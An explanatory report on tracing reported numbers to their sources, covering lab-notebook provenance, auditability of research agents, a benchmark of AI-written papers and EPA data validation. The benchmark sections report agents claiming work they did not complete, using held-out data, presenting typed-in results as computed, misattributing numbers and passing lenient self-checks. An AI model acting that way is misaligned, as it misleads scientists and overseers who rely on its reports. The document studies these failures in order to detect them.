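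A matching hash does not prove that the file's contents are correct. If the laboratory entered milligrams instead of micrograms, the hash will still match. It also does not prove that the script read this file, since an agent could hash one version and analyse another. Someone could also alter the file and replace the recorded hash, so the hash is useful against tampering only if another party has a copy of the original hash.

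A mismatch is ambiguous as well. Saving a table with different line endings changes the hash without changing a single concentration.

The choice of hash function matters if someone might cheat. MD5, an older function, still detects accidental damage well, but researchers showed in 2004 that they could construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. An agent or a company that creates a file could therefore prepare two versions and later swap one for the other. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

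A broken custody seal also shows that someone has opened the cooler, even if only to look inside, but reading a file leaves its hash unchanged. If the county withholds half of its medical records from the agent, a matching hash shows that nobody has altered them. The county would also need an access log to show that the agent has never read them.

### One laboratory's notebook

In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) examined how well these links are preserved in ordinary work. They studied APS ELN, a digital notebook in which a materials laboratory in China stores its sample descriptions, instrument files and results. People and language-model agents both write to it. Between March and October 2026, its log recorded 7,710 entries, 26 percent of them from the agents. Within a working session, the agents typically made an entry every one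 or two seconds, while people made one every 9 to 23 seconds.

Penkov and Shen traced eight studies from the sample to the stored numbers. The notebook has file readers, which are programs that extract values from instrument files. For each stored number, they ran the readers on the files attached to the same study and checked whether the number came out again. In the six studies that people had recorded by hand, half of the numbers did:

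| Handwritten studies | Stored numbers | Matched a file | Differed | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on coatings, etching and wear | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Three on X-ray optics | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The nine numbers without a counterpart may still be correct. For example, the software that read surface-height files extracted only the total height range, so its output could not be used to confirm the thickness of any film.

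The four numbers that differed are more worrying. One hardness value was 14.1 gigapascals in the notebook, but the reader returned 8.97 from the attached file. Someone might have changed the file, updated the reader or selected different measurement points. Nobody could tell which, because the notebook did not record the reader's version and 62 percent of its files had no hash. Even the 13 matching numbers were typed in by hand. Another entry gave a coating's thickness as 319.4 metres because someone had chosen the wrong unit.

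The other two studies were recorded by an AI agent and by software working from an agent's logs. Their text gave the source file, job and accepted curve fit for every reported number, and all four numbers that Penkov and Shen spot-checked matched. But neither study stored any results in the table meant for them, and one had 397 attached files but no stored values at all. A person could follow these citations, but software would have to interpret the text before it could search or recheck them.

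The two studies suggest that agents will readily cite their sources and that the notebook needs a place for the citations. Two studies are too few to show that agents keep better records than people.

### Attaching each number to its source

Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook so that every number has a source record. If a reader extracted the number, the record identifies the file, the reader and its version, and the quantity extracted. The notebook labels typed numbers "Manual" and numbers without a source "Unknown". Editing an extracted number changes its label to "Manual".

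Some numbers also depend on a choice that isn't recorded in the raw file. To measure a coating's thickness from a height map, someone marks one rectangle on the coating and another on the bare surface, and the software compares their heights. The notebook now stores the coordinates of both rectangles.

For numbers that combine several measurements, the server does the arithmetic itself instead of accepting an answer from the agent. One example is the wear rate of a coating after a weight has rubbed back and forth on it:

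K = A / (2FN)

Here A is the cross-sectional area of the worn track, F is the load and N is the number of cycles. The formula has a 2 because each cycle crosses the track twice, and the length of the track cancels out. In one test, three measurements of A averaged 0.00598 mm², the load was 9.81 newtons and there were 1,000 cycles, so K was 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. The record contains the formula's version and all the inputs, so a later change to any of them will show.

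A "drift check" reruns every reader and formula with the stored choices and flags any number that changes. It also flags missing files and new reader versions.

To test the redesign, agents recorded two new studies in empty notebooks, one on X-ray reflection from a cobalt-carbon multilayer and the other on coating wear. Their instructions required every number to come from a reader or a formula. The agents stored 46 numbers and attached 19 files, and the drift check found no changes.

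That result is weaker than it sounds, because the check ran the same readers on the same files soon after the agents had stored the numbers, so any drift would have indicated a software fault. A separate script that worked from the raw files without the readers provides better evidence. It reproduced 44 of the numbers closely. For the other two, it used simpler rules for selecting the data and came within 4 and 10 percent.

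Neither test shows that the measurements were right. The agents stored coating thicknesses between 316 and 358 nanometres, but other placements of the rectangles gave values from 230 to 770. A reviewer can now see which rectangles an agent used, but still has to judge whether they were sensible.

The redesign has not been through months of routine use, and Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook. The redesign still lacks part of the record proposed above for the benzene claim. When someone edits a number, the log shows that an edit took place but the old number is lost, which would break the rules for a field logbook.

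Other notebooks have larger gaps. Penkov and Shen searched the documentation and source code of five other platforms and found none that linked an individual number to both its source file and the version of the software that extracted it. However, three of the five keep previous values, which APS ELN does not do.

### How cheap checking has to be

A complete record is of little use if it takes a week to read. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, or E(verify) ≪ E(generate). The reviewers may use only the agent's outputs, the sources it cites and a structured record connecting the two. An agent is not auditable if reviewers have to repeat experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from its logs.

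They propose four measures. Suppose the agent's report on the depot makes 20 claims:

| Measure | What it means | Invented result for the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources | 18 of 20, or 0.90 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source really supports the claim | 24 of 30, or 0.80 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the report discloses | 2 of 5, or 0.40 |
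| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 6 minutes |

Coverage alone is not enough. The 90 percent claim has a complete path, but it counts against soundness because two results of "not detected" do not support a decline. Rasheed and colleagues score support with software that estimates whether a source implies a claim, and that software would need to treat U as "not detected". Contradiction transparency is even harder to measure, because someone first has to find all five conflicts, including the three that the report left out.

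Their case against relying on logs comes from an evaluation of The AI Scientist, the predecessor of the v2 system that Luo and colleagues tested. The system was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Accuracy improved but computation rose by 23 percent, and its paper still claimed better training efficiency. The evaluators needed hours to trace this through the code and logs. The logs recorded what had run, but not why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency.

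The definition has a problem because it compares the time needed to check a report with the time needed to produce it. At 6 minutes per claim, an expert needs two hours to check the depot report. If the agent wrote it in ten minutes, the report fails by a wide margin, although two hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a decision about cleaning up an aquifer. If a faster agent produced the same report with the same record, the report would count as even less auditable. The average checking time per claim seems a better standard, since it does not depend on the agent's speed.

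The rule against repeating work also needs an exception for quick reruns. Repeating a month-long experiment defeats the purpose of an audit, but rerunning `trend.py` takes seconds and is the fastest way to confirm that it produces the 90 percent figure. The drift check in APS ELN works the same way.

### What current systems release

Most published research agents do not release enough for a reader to follow a number back to its run. *Autonomous Research Agents*, the August 2026 survey, looked at what 24 runnable systems make available:

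| Released | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that a second run can repeat them. An execution trace is a log of what the system did. Without either, readers of the other 15 systems' papers can inspect the code but will have trouble telling which run produced a given result.

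These counts are fairly reliable. One person coded every system from the full text of its paper. A second person coded ten of them from the abstracts alone and agreed with the first on released materials 90 percent of the time. The survey did not test whether the released code runs, and code often does not. Penkov and Shen cite a 2024 study by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its results). Only 1,203 ran without errors, even though the software each notebook depended on could be installed.

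Better records are possible. The "Robot Scientist" systems of the 2000s, which planned and ran biology experiments, kept machine-readable logs of their hypotheses and provenance. Records can also be kept at large scale, since a ledger for 936 AI-run studies covers 1.92 million numbers.

### Who should keep the log

A custody form needs two signatures at each handover partly so that one person can catch the other's mistakes. An agent with full control of its workspace can write the script, the result and the log itself. It might record a run that never took place, either deliberately or because it wrote the log at the end of a long task and got the details wrong.

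The software that runs the agent can produce a stronger record because it starts every command. It can assign the run number, hash each input as the script opens it, and save the log where the agent cannot change it. APS ELN does some of this. Its server computes the hashes and the wear rate and records each entry in an append-only log. The log also marks entries that come through the agents' interface. Agents were using the first author's account, so without that mark some of their entries would have looked like his own work, as if a technician had signed a custody form with a supervisor's name.

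The agent still has to supply part of the record. The software can log that `trend.py` wrote a number to line 12, but not that the second paragraph on page 3 relies on it. It's reasonable to let the agent provide that link, because a reviewer can check line 12. APS ELN likewise lets an agent name the source file for a number. The server rejects files from unrelated parts of the project, and the drift check will flag the number if the reader extracts a different one. There is no such check on an agent's account of when or how many times it ran something, so the system should record those details.

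That leaves the people who operate the system, who may want a particular result as much as the depot's owner does. They can make later changes detectable by chaining the log, so that each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

Here H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40 of 200, every hash from the 40th onwards changes. An operator who controls the whole log could recompute all those hashes, so the operator has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator or a journal, at regular intervals. The outsider does not need to see the data.

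A chained log does not reveal runs that the operator never entered. To expose such omissions, the system could number each run and register it with the outsider before it starts. If the county ran its arsenic analysis ten times and reported one result, the register would show the other nine runs.

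## Numbers attached to the wrong experiment in AI-written papers

Misattribution means reporting a real number that measures something other than what the paper says it does. Fabrication means reporting a value or a piece of work that nobody produced. The two are hard to tell apart without a custody record for each number. A benchmark from October 2026 and a re-analysis published later that month show how often agents' papers have these problems.

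### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Kim, Geng et al., 2026) tested AI agents on unsolved research problems. Scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories supplied fifteen of their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. For each paper, they also supplied an unpublished follow-up idea and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all fifteen follow-ups, producing 135 papers with their workspaces.

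There was no answer key, so Kim and colleagues turned the conditions into a long list of specific questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model, graded each submission four times, and a paper passed a question only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

The questions form three gates. The first covers integrity, meaning whether the paper honestly describes the work in the files. The second covers completeness, and the third covers the scientist's own conditions. A paper must pass every question in a gate. Environmental review also checks the data before anyone interprets them, though Kim and colleagues don't make this comparison.

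The integrity gate stopped 114 of the 135 papers. Of the 21 that passed, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed. Only one of the 21 was also complete, and no paper met all of the scientist's conditions.

A paper could fail on integrity for several reasons at once:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
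| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the comparison method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

The 68 papers in the third row contain fabrication as defined above, although some cases are small. One paper claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

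Some false claims start with an agent's own faulty check. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, planned to test four families of models at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. It then based its completion check on the script instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A reviewer who compared the runs with the plan, as in environmental verification, would have noticed the missing runs. Kim and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had judged its own work too leniently in 58 of them.

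### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed gate does not show what is wrong with any particular number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore went through all 540 judgements, four for each paper, and then checked individual numbers by hand.

In the judgements, most failures came from questions about whether the paper matched the work. Papers failed 52 percent of the questions on whether the code matched its description and 38 percent of those on whether numbers were traceable. They failed only 1 percent of the questions on typed-in results.

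For the hand check, annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |

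Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were somewhere in the agent's own files. Easily traced numbers were more common in the sample than in a typical paper. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81 percent.

One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that figure came from the comparison method. Another presented a standard deviation from a different run as an average error. In both cases the agent had produced and recorded the number, then reported it as something else.

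Other cases are less clear. One paper gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 the annotators found was one step's duration in seconds, and that match could easily be a coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately made reported numbers wrong by shifting the last digit by seven, 88 percent of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would probably match something too, and would then count as "wrong source". Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but four in five may overstate its share.

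The six numbers in the "not found" group do not prove fabrication either. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

### How the checker works

Checking numbers by hand is slow, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result its sentence describes. It compares words and values without using a language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same files. It works in five steps:

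1. Collect the claims. The program extracts numbers that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It keeps the 160 characters around each one or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. Collect the evidence. It lists the numbers in result files and logs, together with the words in each entry's name, line and file path. It skips the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because an agent can write a number there without running anything.
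3. Match the values. An entry matches if it rounds to the reported number. If nothing matches outside large dumps of raw data, the program marks the claim "untraced".
4. Compare the words. Each matching entry gets a score for how many words it shares with the claim, and the program keeps the best one.
5. Try decoys. The program repeats the search with the same sentence and ten wrong numbers, which it makes by moving the last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If a decoy scores as well as the reported number, the match may be luck.

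The score in step 4 is:

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Here C is the set of meaningful words around the claim and E is the set around the entry. |C ∩ E| is the number of words they share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no words. An entry with a long, vague description scores lower because its extra words increase |C ∪ E|.

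The program certifies a claim if the score is at least 0.12 and beats all ten decoys. A claim that has a match but fails either test is "unattributed".

### One number in three files

Take an invented paper about predicting arsenic in wells, with the sentence "The new model's mean accuracy on unseen wells was 0.84." Its meaningful words are "new", "model", "mean", "accuracy", "unseen" and "wells". Three result files contain a number that rounds to 0.84:

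| File | Entry | Value | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `new_model/test.json` | `mean_accuracy` | 0.8412 | 4 | 0.62 |
| `old_model/test.json` | `mean_accuracy` | 0.8379 | 3 | 0.43 |
| `timing.log` | `seconds per step` | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

The first entry has five words, including "test", which is not in the sentence. The entry and the sentence share four words and contain seven distinct words in total, so the score is 4/√(7 × 6), or 0.62. The decoys run from 0.74 to 0.94 in steps of 0.02, leaving out 0.84. No decoy matches anything in these files, so the program certifies the claim and names the first file as its source.

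Suppose the new model's accuracy was 0.78, but the agent copied the old model's 0.84 by mistake. The best match for 0.84 is the old model's file, with a score of 0.43. That is well above 0.12, so the word score alone would not catch the mistake. However, 0.78 is one of the decoys, and it matches the new model's file with a score of 0.62. Because the decoy scores higher, the program does not certify the claim.

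The program can still make mistakes. If the true accuracy had been 0.79, no decoy would have matched it, because the decoys move in steps of two. The program would then have certified the old model's result as the new model's.

### Why finding a number is not enough

A simpler check would search the files for 0.84 and accept the claim if the number turned up, so it would accept both the correct sentence and the mistaken one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this check on two samples, and it accepted 87 percent of the unsupported numbers in one and 95 percent in the other, counting both the "wrong source" and "not found" groups as unsupported. The check can't do much better, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition and many other numbers match by chance.

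The full program is much stricter. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had labelled 78 of those 85 (92 percent) as traceable. Its thresholds were set before labelling began, so nobody could have tuned them to fit the labels. A certified number can still be scientifically wrong, because the program does not test whether the experiment was sound.

The tradeoff is low coverage. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept for the final test, the program certified an estimated 23 percent of all reported results, leaving the rest for someone else to check.

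Most of those remaining numbers are fine. Across both samples, the program left 126 results uncertified, and the annotators could trace 80 of them, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong about 63 percent of the time. The program often misses a good number because its sentence reports several results at once, so the words it shares with the right log entry make up less of the sentence, or because a vaguely named log entry scores higher. A laboratory's "not detected" needs similar caution, since it doesn't prove that a substance is absent.

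A language model can check more of the numbers than the program can, but it also accepts more unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same sentences and the three best-matching entries for each. It recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers, compared with 49 percent for the program. But it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them from the wrong source, while the program accepted 7. On results not used for tuning, the two agreed on 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable. It therefore seems sensible to certify numbers with the program where possible, then use a language model to choose which of the rest a person should check first.

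The program's results for some agents also differ from the judge's. The program could process 99 of the papers, which contained 14,577 eligible numbers, or about 147 per paper. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about whether numbers were traceable. The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly on integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the program certified 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63 percent of Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 gets its headline numbers right and is less careful with the rest, but they have not labelled enough of its numbers to be sure.

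### Two swapped bottles

Environmental data can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the technician at the fuel depot swaps the labels on two bottles, one from a clean well and one from a contaminated well. The laboratory accurately measures 0.3 and 12 micrograms of benzene per litre. The blank, spike recovery and calibration checks all pass, but the state orders a cleanup around the wrong well.

Searching the data package for 12 won't reveal the swap, because the number is there. Most QC samples won't reveal it either, because they test the measurement and not the label. A duplicate could, but only if the technician took it from one of the two wells and labelled it correctly.

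The reviewer has to check the labels themselves. In training slides on data usability, the environmental consultancy TRC (2023) tells project staff to get confirmation when samples reach the laboratory, and to check that the laboratory copied the sample numbers correctly and logged each sample for the right analyses. These checks would catch a swap at the laboratory, but if the technician mixed up the bottles at the wells, all the paperwork may match the wrong labels. The only clue might be that a well with a clean history suddenly looks contaminated, and the state would have to resample both wells.

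An agent's mistake is usually easier to correct, because the right number is often still in the workspace. To prevent such mistakes, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from their result files instead of retyping them. An agent could still insert the wrong entry, but a reviewer would see which entry it had used.

### A second judge passed twice as many papers

The count of 114 failures depends on the judge as well as the papers. GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers along with the others, and its own did best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same questions.

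GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of the 30 papers on integrity, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. They agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. So OpenAI's lead does not seem to come only from GPT-6 Astra favouring its own company. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but 30 papers are too few to show whether that was favouritism.

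The pass rate is so sensitive because a paper has to pass all of its integrity questions, and there are about 18. If a judge has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly failing an honest paper on each question, the paper has a 70 percent chance of passing the gate. At a 4 percent error rate, the paper's chance of passing falls to 48 percent.

The gap between agents also grows when an attempt must pass every check. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 tasks from researchers' ongoing projects, each with its own checklist. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90 percent of the checklist items and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 89 percent. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed every item in 57 percent of its attempts, compared with 40 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

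Chance may explain part of the gap between the judges. When Kim and colleagues had both models grade 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 87 percent of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69 percent. In the comparison by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. But seven of the eight disagreements went in the same direction, which suggests a real difference in strictness. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may also have contributed to the gap.

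Nobody has established which judge is more accurate. Kim and colleagues asked the scientists behind the original papers to assess AI-written follow-ups. The grading matched all 41 of their judgements on whether a follow-up had met its goal, but the scientists were not checking numbers against files.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do legal research, shows how to choose a judge more carefully. It compared several models with human experts. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the answers, and the chosen model passed 66.3 percent. Another model agreed with the experts slightly more often overall, but most of its mistakes were too strict, and one-sided mistakes add up when an answer has to pass every question. A similar comparison for the integrity questions would need experts willing to search through the agents' files. Without one, the ranking of the three groups of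 agents is better supported than the figure of 114 failures.

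## EPA's staged validation of laboratory data

Readers who know only that someone checked a data set can't tell whether the reviewer just counted the samples or recalculated every result from the instrument's signals. In Superfund, EPA's offices and contractors often used different review procedures and described them differently, which could cause problems when a project manager had to combine their data.

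EPA's *Guidance for Labeling Externally Validated Laboratory Analytical Data for Superfund Use* (2009) gives reviewers outside the laboratory that produced the data a common vocabulary for describing their reviews. It divides the reviews into five stages and recommends that reviewers attach a short code to each result to show which stage they completed.

### What each stage adds

The five stages contain 39 recommended checks:

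| Stage | Checks | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Confirms that the package covers the requested samples and analyses, and that the samples arrived in acceptable condition |
| 2A | 7 | Compares holding times, blanks, spikes and duplicates with their limits |
| 2B | 7 | Compares calibrations and other instrument tests with their limits |
| 3 | 13 | Recalculates results from the instrument's responses |
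| 4 | 3 | Inspects the instrument's outputs, such as its graphs |

Each stage includes the ones before it, so a Stage 2B review covers 23 checks. The listed checks are a minimum, and some apply only to certain kinds of data. Two Stage 1 checks concern radioactivity, so at most 37 of the listed checks apply to a benzene result.

The reviewer can work from the laboratory's summary forms through Stage 2B. Stages 3 and 4 also require the raw data, according to the Department of Defense's *Data Validation Guidelines Module 1* (2020), so if either stage is needed, the project plan should specify it before the laboratory prepares the data package.

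The department uses EPA's stage names but divides the checks a little differently. Its reviewers check field blanks and field duplicates in Stage 1, while EPA lists trip and equipment blanks under Stage 2A. Stage 1 validation on a military project can therefore cover more than it does on an EPA project.

### One benzene result, stage by stage

EPA's 2009 guidance includes a sample spreadsheet whose first result is benzene in water at 6.6 micrograms per litre (µg/L), with the qualifier J. Suppose this result came from another well at the fuel depot, where the action level is 5 µg/L. EPA does not give the measurements behind its example, so the ones below are illustrative.

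At Stage 1, the reviewer confirms that the package includes this sample and that the laboratory used the requested method, reported benzene in the right units and recorded the dates. The water arrived at 4°C, which is cold enough. So far, the reviewer has not looked at any evidence that 6.6 is correct.

Stage 2A brings in the holding time and the QC samples. The limits here come from EPA's *National Functional Guidelines for Superfund Organic Methods Data Review* (2016), which explain how to judge each check and what to do if it fails. The laboratory analysed the water eight days after the technician collected it. The guidelines allow 14 days for cooled water preserved with acid, but only seven without the acid. The blank is clean. For the spike, the laboratory added 10 µg/L of benzene to a portion of the sample and measured 14.1:

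recovery = (14.1 − 6.6) / 10 = 0.75, or 75 percent

The guidelines' method for trace concentrations allows spike recoveries of 76 to 127 percent for benzene. If the project uses those limits, the spike fails by one percentage point and the result becomes 6.6 J.

At Stage 2B, the reviewer checks the instrument. The laboratory used a gas chromatograph to separate the compounds in the sample and a connected mass spectrometer to break each compound into charged fragments and sort them by mass. The reviewer confirms that the laboratory tested the spectrometer every 12 hours, calibrated it with enough standards, and ran calibration checks before and after the sample, and that all of these passed.

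Stage 3 tests the laboratory's arithmetic. The instrument records benzene as a peak on a graph, and a larger area under the peak means more benzene. Because the instrument's sensitivity varies slightly from one run to the next, the laboratory adds the same amount of another compound, the internal standard, to every sample and compares the two peaks:

C = (A × C_IS) / (A_IS × RF)

C is the benzene concentration and A is the area of its peak. C_IS and A_IS are the concentration and peak area of the internal standard. RF is the response factor from the calibration, which shows how strongly the instrument responds to benzene compared with the same concentration of the internal standard. With a benzene peak of 33,000, an internal standard peak of 100,000 at 50 µg/L and a response factor of 2.5:

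C = (33,000 × 50) / (100,000 × 2.5) = 6.6 µg/L

The recalculated result matches the reported one. If the laboratory had entered a response factor of 2.0 by mistake, it would have reported 8.3, and the reviewer would have found the error at this step. The reviewer also recalculates the response factor and the spike recovery, because a mistake in either could otherwise go unnoticed.

At Stage 3, the reviewer accepts the peak area of 33,000 as given. At Stage 4, the reviewer looks at the graph, called a chromatogram, to check whether the peak is benzene and whether the laboratory measured its area correctly. To count as benzene, the peak has to appear at nearly the same relative time as in the calibration standard, and its fragments have to appear in similar proportions. For example, if a fragment is half as abundant as the most common fragment in the standard, it has to be between 30 and 70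 percent as abundant as that fragment in the sample.

Suppose the reviewer finds that a second compound overlaps with benzene and accounts for 9,000 of the 33,000 area. The correct area is 24,000, and the concentration is 4.8 µg/L, below the action level. The Stage 3 calculation exactly reproduced 6.6 µg/L because it used the same wrong area. EPA's guidance concerns only laboratory data, but rerunning an AI agent's script has the same weakness.

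A missed compound is harder to find than a wrongly identified one. Laboratories have to submit supporting data for each compound they detect, but they provide less evidence for a "not detected" result. A reviewer may find the missed compound under another name in the list of compounds the laboratory identified only tentatively.

### Why a higher stage does not mean better data

If there is no overlapping peak, the result is 6.6 J after both Stage 2A and Stage 4. The extra work has not made the measurement more accurate. In a note to reviewers, EPA says that a higher stage does not usually produce better data, but the quality of the data "becomes more transparent". The user can then judge more easily whether the data suit the decision.

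Likewise, if the second compound is there, the measurement was just as bad before anyone looked at the chromatogram, and the Stage 4 review only revealed the problem. A project manager who treats Stage 4 as a sign of high-quality data could therefore prefer a bad result reviewed at Stage 4 to a good one reviewed only at Stage 2A.

Review can improve data indirectly, by changing what the laboratory does. If a reviewer finds the overlapping peak, the laboratory may be able to correct the result or run the sample again, and a laboratory that expects someone to inspect its chromatograms may take more care with them. But review cannot repair a result if the holding time has already expired or the technician sampled the wrong well.

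### How to read a label

In EPA's spreadsheet, the benzene result carries the code S3VE, which stands for Stage 3 validation, electronic. An M in place of the E means the review was manual, and EM means the reviewer combined software with manual work. Five stages and three methods make 15 codes, and a sixteenth, NV, marks unvalidated results. The code has its own column next to each result, so it can stay with the result when someone merges two datasets.

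The code records how far the review went, and the qualifier records what the reviewer concluded. A benzene result with no qualifier is reassuring if its code is S4VEM, but if its code is NV, the qualifier is missing because no one reviewed the result.

A shared code is useful because older regional names can mean different things. In EPA's *Region 9 Superfund Data Evaluation/Validation Guidance* (2001), a draft from the San Francisco office, "Tier 2" meant a close look at selected substances or locations and a lighter review of everything else. In EPA's *Environmental Data Review Supplement* (2020), the New England office's manual, "Tier 2" includes recalculation and a review of instrument outputs. The New England office has kept its tiers but also has reviewers report the EPA stage.

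Consultants use the stages too. Anchor QEA's *Data Validation Report* (2020), on soil from a closed landfill on Vashon Island, near Seattle, has "EPA Stage 2A" in its title. A reader who knows the system can tell from this label that the review should have covered the blanks, spikes and duplicates but may not have checked the calibrations or the arithmetic.

The code doesn't show how many results the reviewer recalculated. EPA lets reviewers do many of the Stage 3 and 4 checks on "selected" results, so a package can carry S3VM whether the reviewer recalculated every number or a tenth of them. Users have to look in the reviewer's report to find out.

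### From a failed check to a qualifier

A simple pass-or-fail rule would reject the 6.6 because the spike recovery was 75 percent instead of 76. The state would then lose a result that is probably close enough to be useful, and would have to pay for another sample. Ignoring the failure would be no better, because the next laboratory could ask the state to overlook 70 percent. EPA's guidelines keep the number and add a qualifier. For a benzene spike at trace concentrations, they recommend the following:

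| Spike recovery | Benzene detected | Benzene not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | J | R |
| 20% to below 76% | J | UJ |
| 76% to 127% | No qualifier | No qualifier |
| Above 127% | J | No qualifier |

The columns differ because the same failure can affect detections and "not detected" results differently. If the laboratory recovers less than 20 percent of the benzene it added, it could easily miss benzene that was already in the water, so a "not detected" result is unusable. A detection under the same conditions still shows that benzene is present, even if the measured concentration is unreliable. A recovery above 127 percent suggests that the method overstates concentrations, which is no reason to doubt a "not detected" result.

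Some failures also indicate the direction of the error. If the internal standard's peak is less than half its expected size, the calculated benzene concentration will tend to be too high, because that peak is in the denominator of the Stage 3 formula. The guidelines then call for J+, which means "estimated, possibly biased high". J− means the result is estimated and possibly biased low. For a matrix spike like the one at the depot, the national table gives a plain J, but New England's reviewers may use J− if low spike recoveries are the only problem. A J− would help the state here, because a result of 6.6 that is probably too low is stronger evidence that benzene exceeds 5 than one that could be wrong in either direction.

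A detected result gets a J whether the spike recovery was 75 percent or 21 percent, so the letter doesn't show how serious the problem is. If the water suppressed the benzene in the sample as much as it suppressed the spike, the true concentration would be 8.8 µg/L in the first case and about 31 µg/L in the second. EPA therefore wants the qualifiers accompanied by a narrative that describes each problem and how far it extends.

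Reviewers cannot settle every case from the table. EPA gives firm instructions for what the laboratory fully controls, such as calibration and blanks, but leaves more to the reviewer's judgement where site conditions affect the result, as with a spike. The reviewer may need to look for interference in the raw data before choosing a qualifier. EPA also encourages reviewers to talk to the people who will use the data.

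Reviewers also have to use limits that fit the method. EPA wrote the first guidelines in the 1990s, and each edition goes with a particular version of its laboratory contract. In October 2026, the newest edition for organic compounds listed on EPA's *Superfund CLP National Functional Guidelines for Data Review* web page was from November 2020 and was for contract version SFAM01.1. EPA had issued SFAM02.1 in February 2026, and a reviewer cannot assume that every limit is the same in both versions.

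### Choosing a stage and checking a fraction

EPA's labelling guidance leaves the choice of stage to the project's QAPP rather than prescribing one for each kind of decision. The regional offices are more specific. In its manual, the New England office requires at least an automated review of contract laboratory data, and prefers recalculation and inspection of instrument outputs for assessments of risk to people or wildlife. The San Francisco office's draft suggested a light review for emergencies and for routine monitoring at well-studied sites, and an in-depth review for data that EPA might use in enforcement.

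A project can also vary the depth of review within one data package. A laboratory method often reports dozens of compounds, but perhaps only four were ever used at the depot. Under the San Francisco draft, reviewers could examine those four fully and the rest more lightly. The draft also directs reviewers to results near an action level, so for the depot they would check the chromatogram behind the 6.6 before the one behind a result of 300.

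Reviewers can save more time by recalculating only some of the results. EPA permits this at Stages 3 and 4, provided that they recalculate more if the first ones reveal a problem. The San Francisco draft also calls for a fuller review of any package with major deficiencies, and suggests that the project may then need to review a larger share of its other packages in depth. The Department of Defense advises that significant deviations at any stage may call for validation at a higher stage to find the cause.

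How well recalculating a sample of results works depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the depot's laboratory reports 200 benzene results in ten batches of 20, and the reviewer recalculates 20 of them at random. If a single result is wrong, the reviewer has a 10 percent chance of picking it. If the laboratory used the wrong response factor for a whole batch, the chance of picking at least one result from that batch is about 89 percent. Picking two results at random from each batch guarantees that the reviewer checks the faulty batch, with the same number of recalculations, but the chance of finding a single wrong result is still 10 percent.

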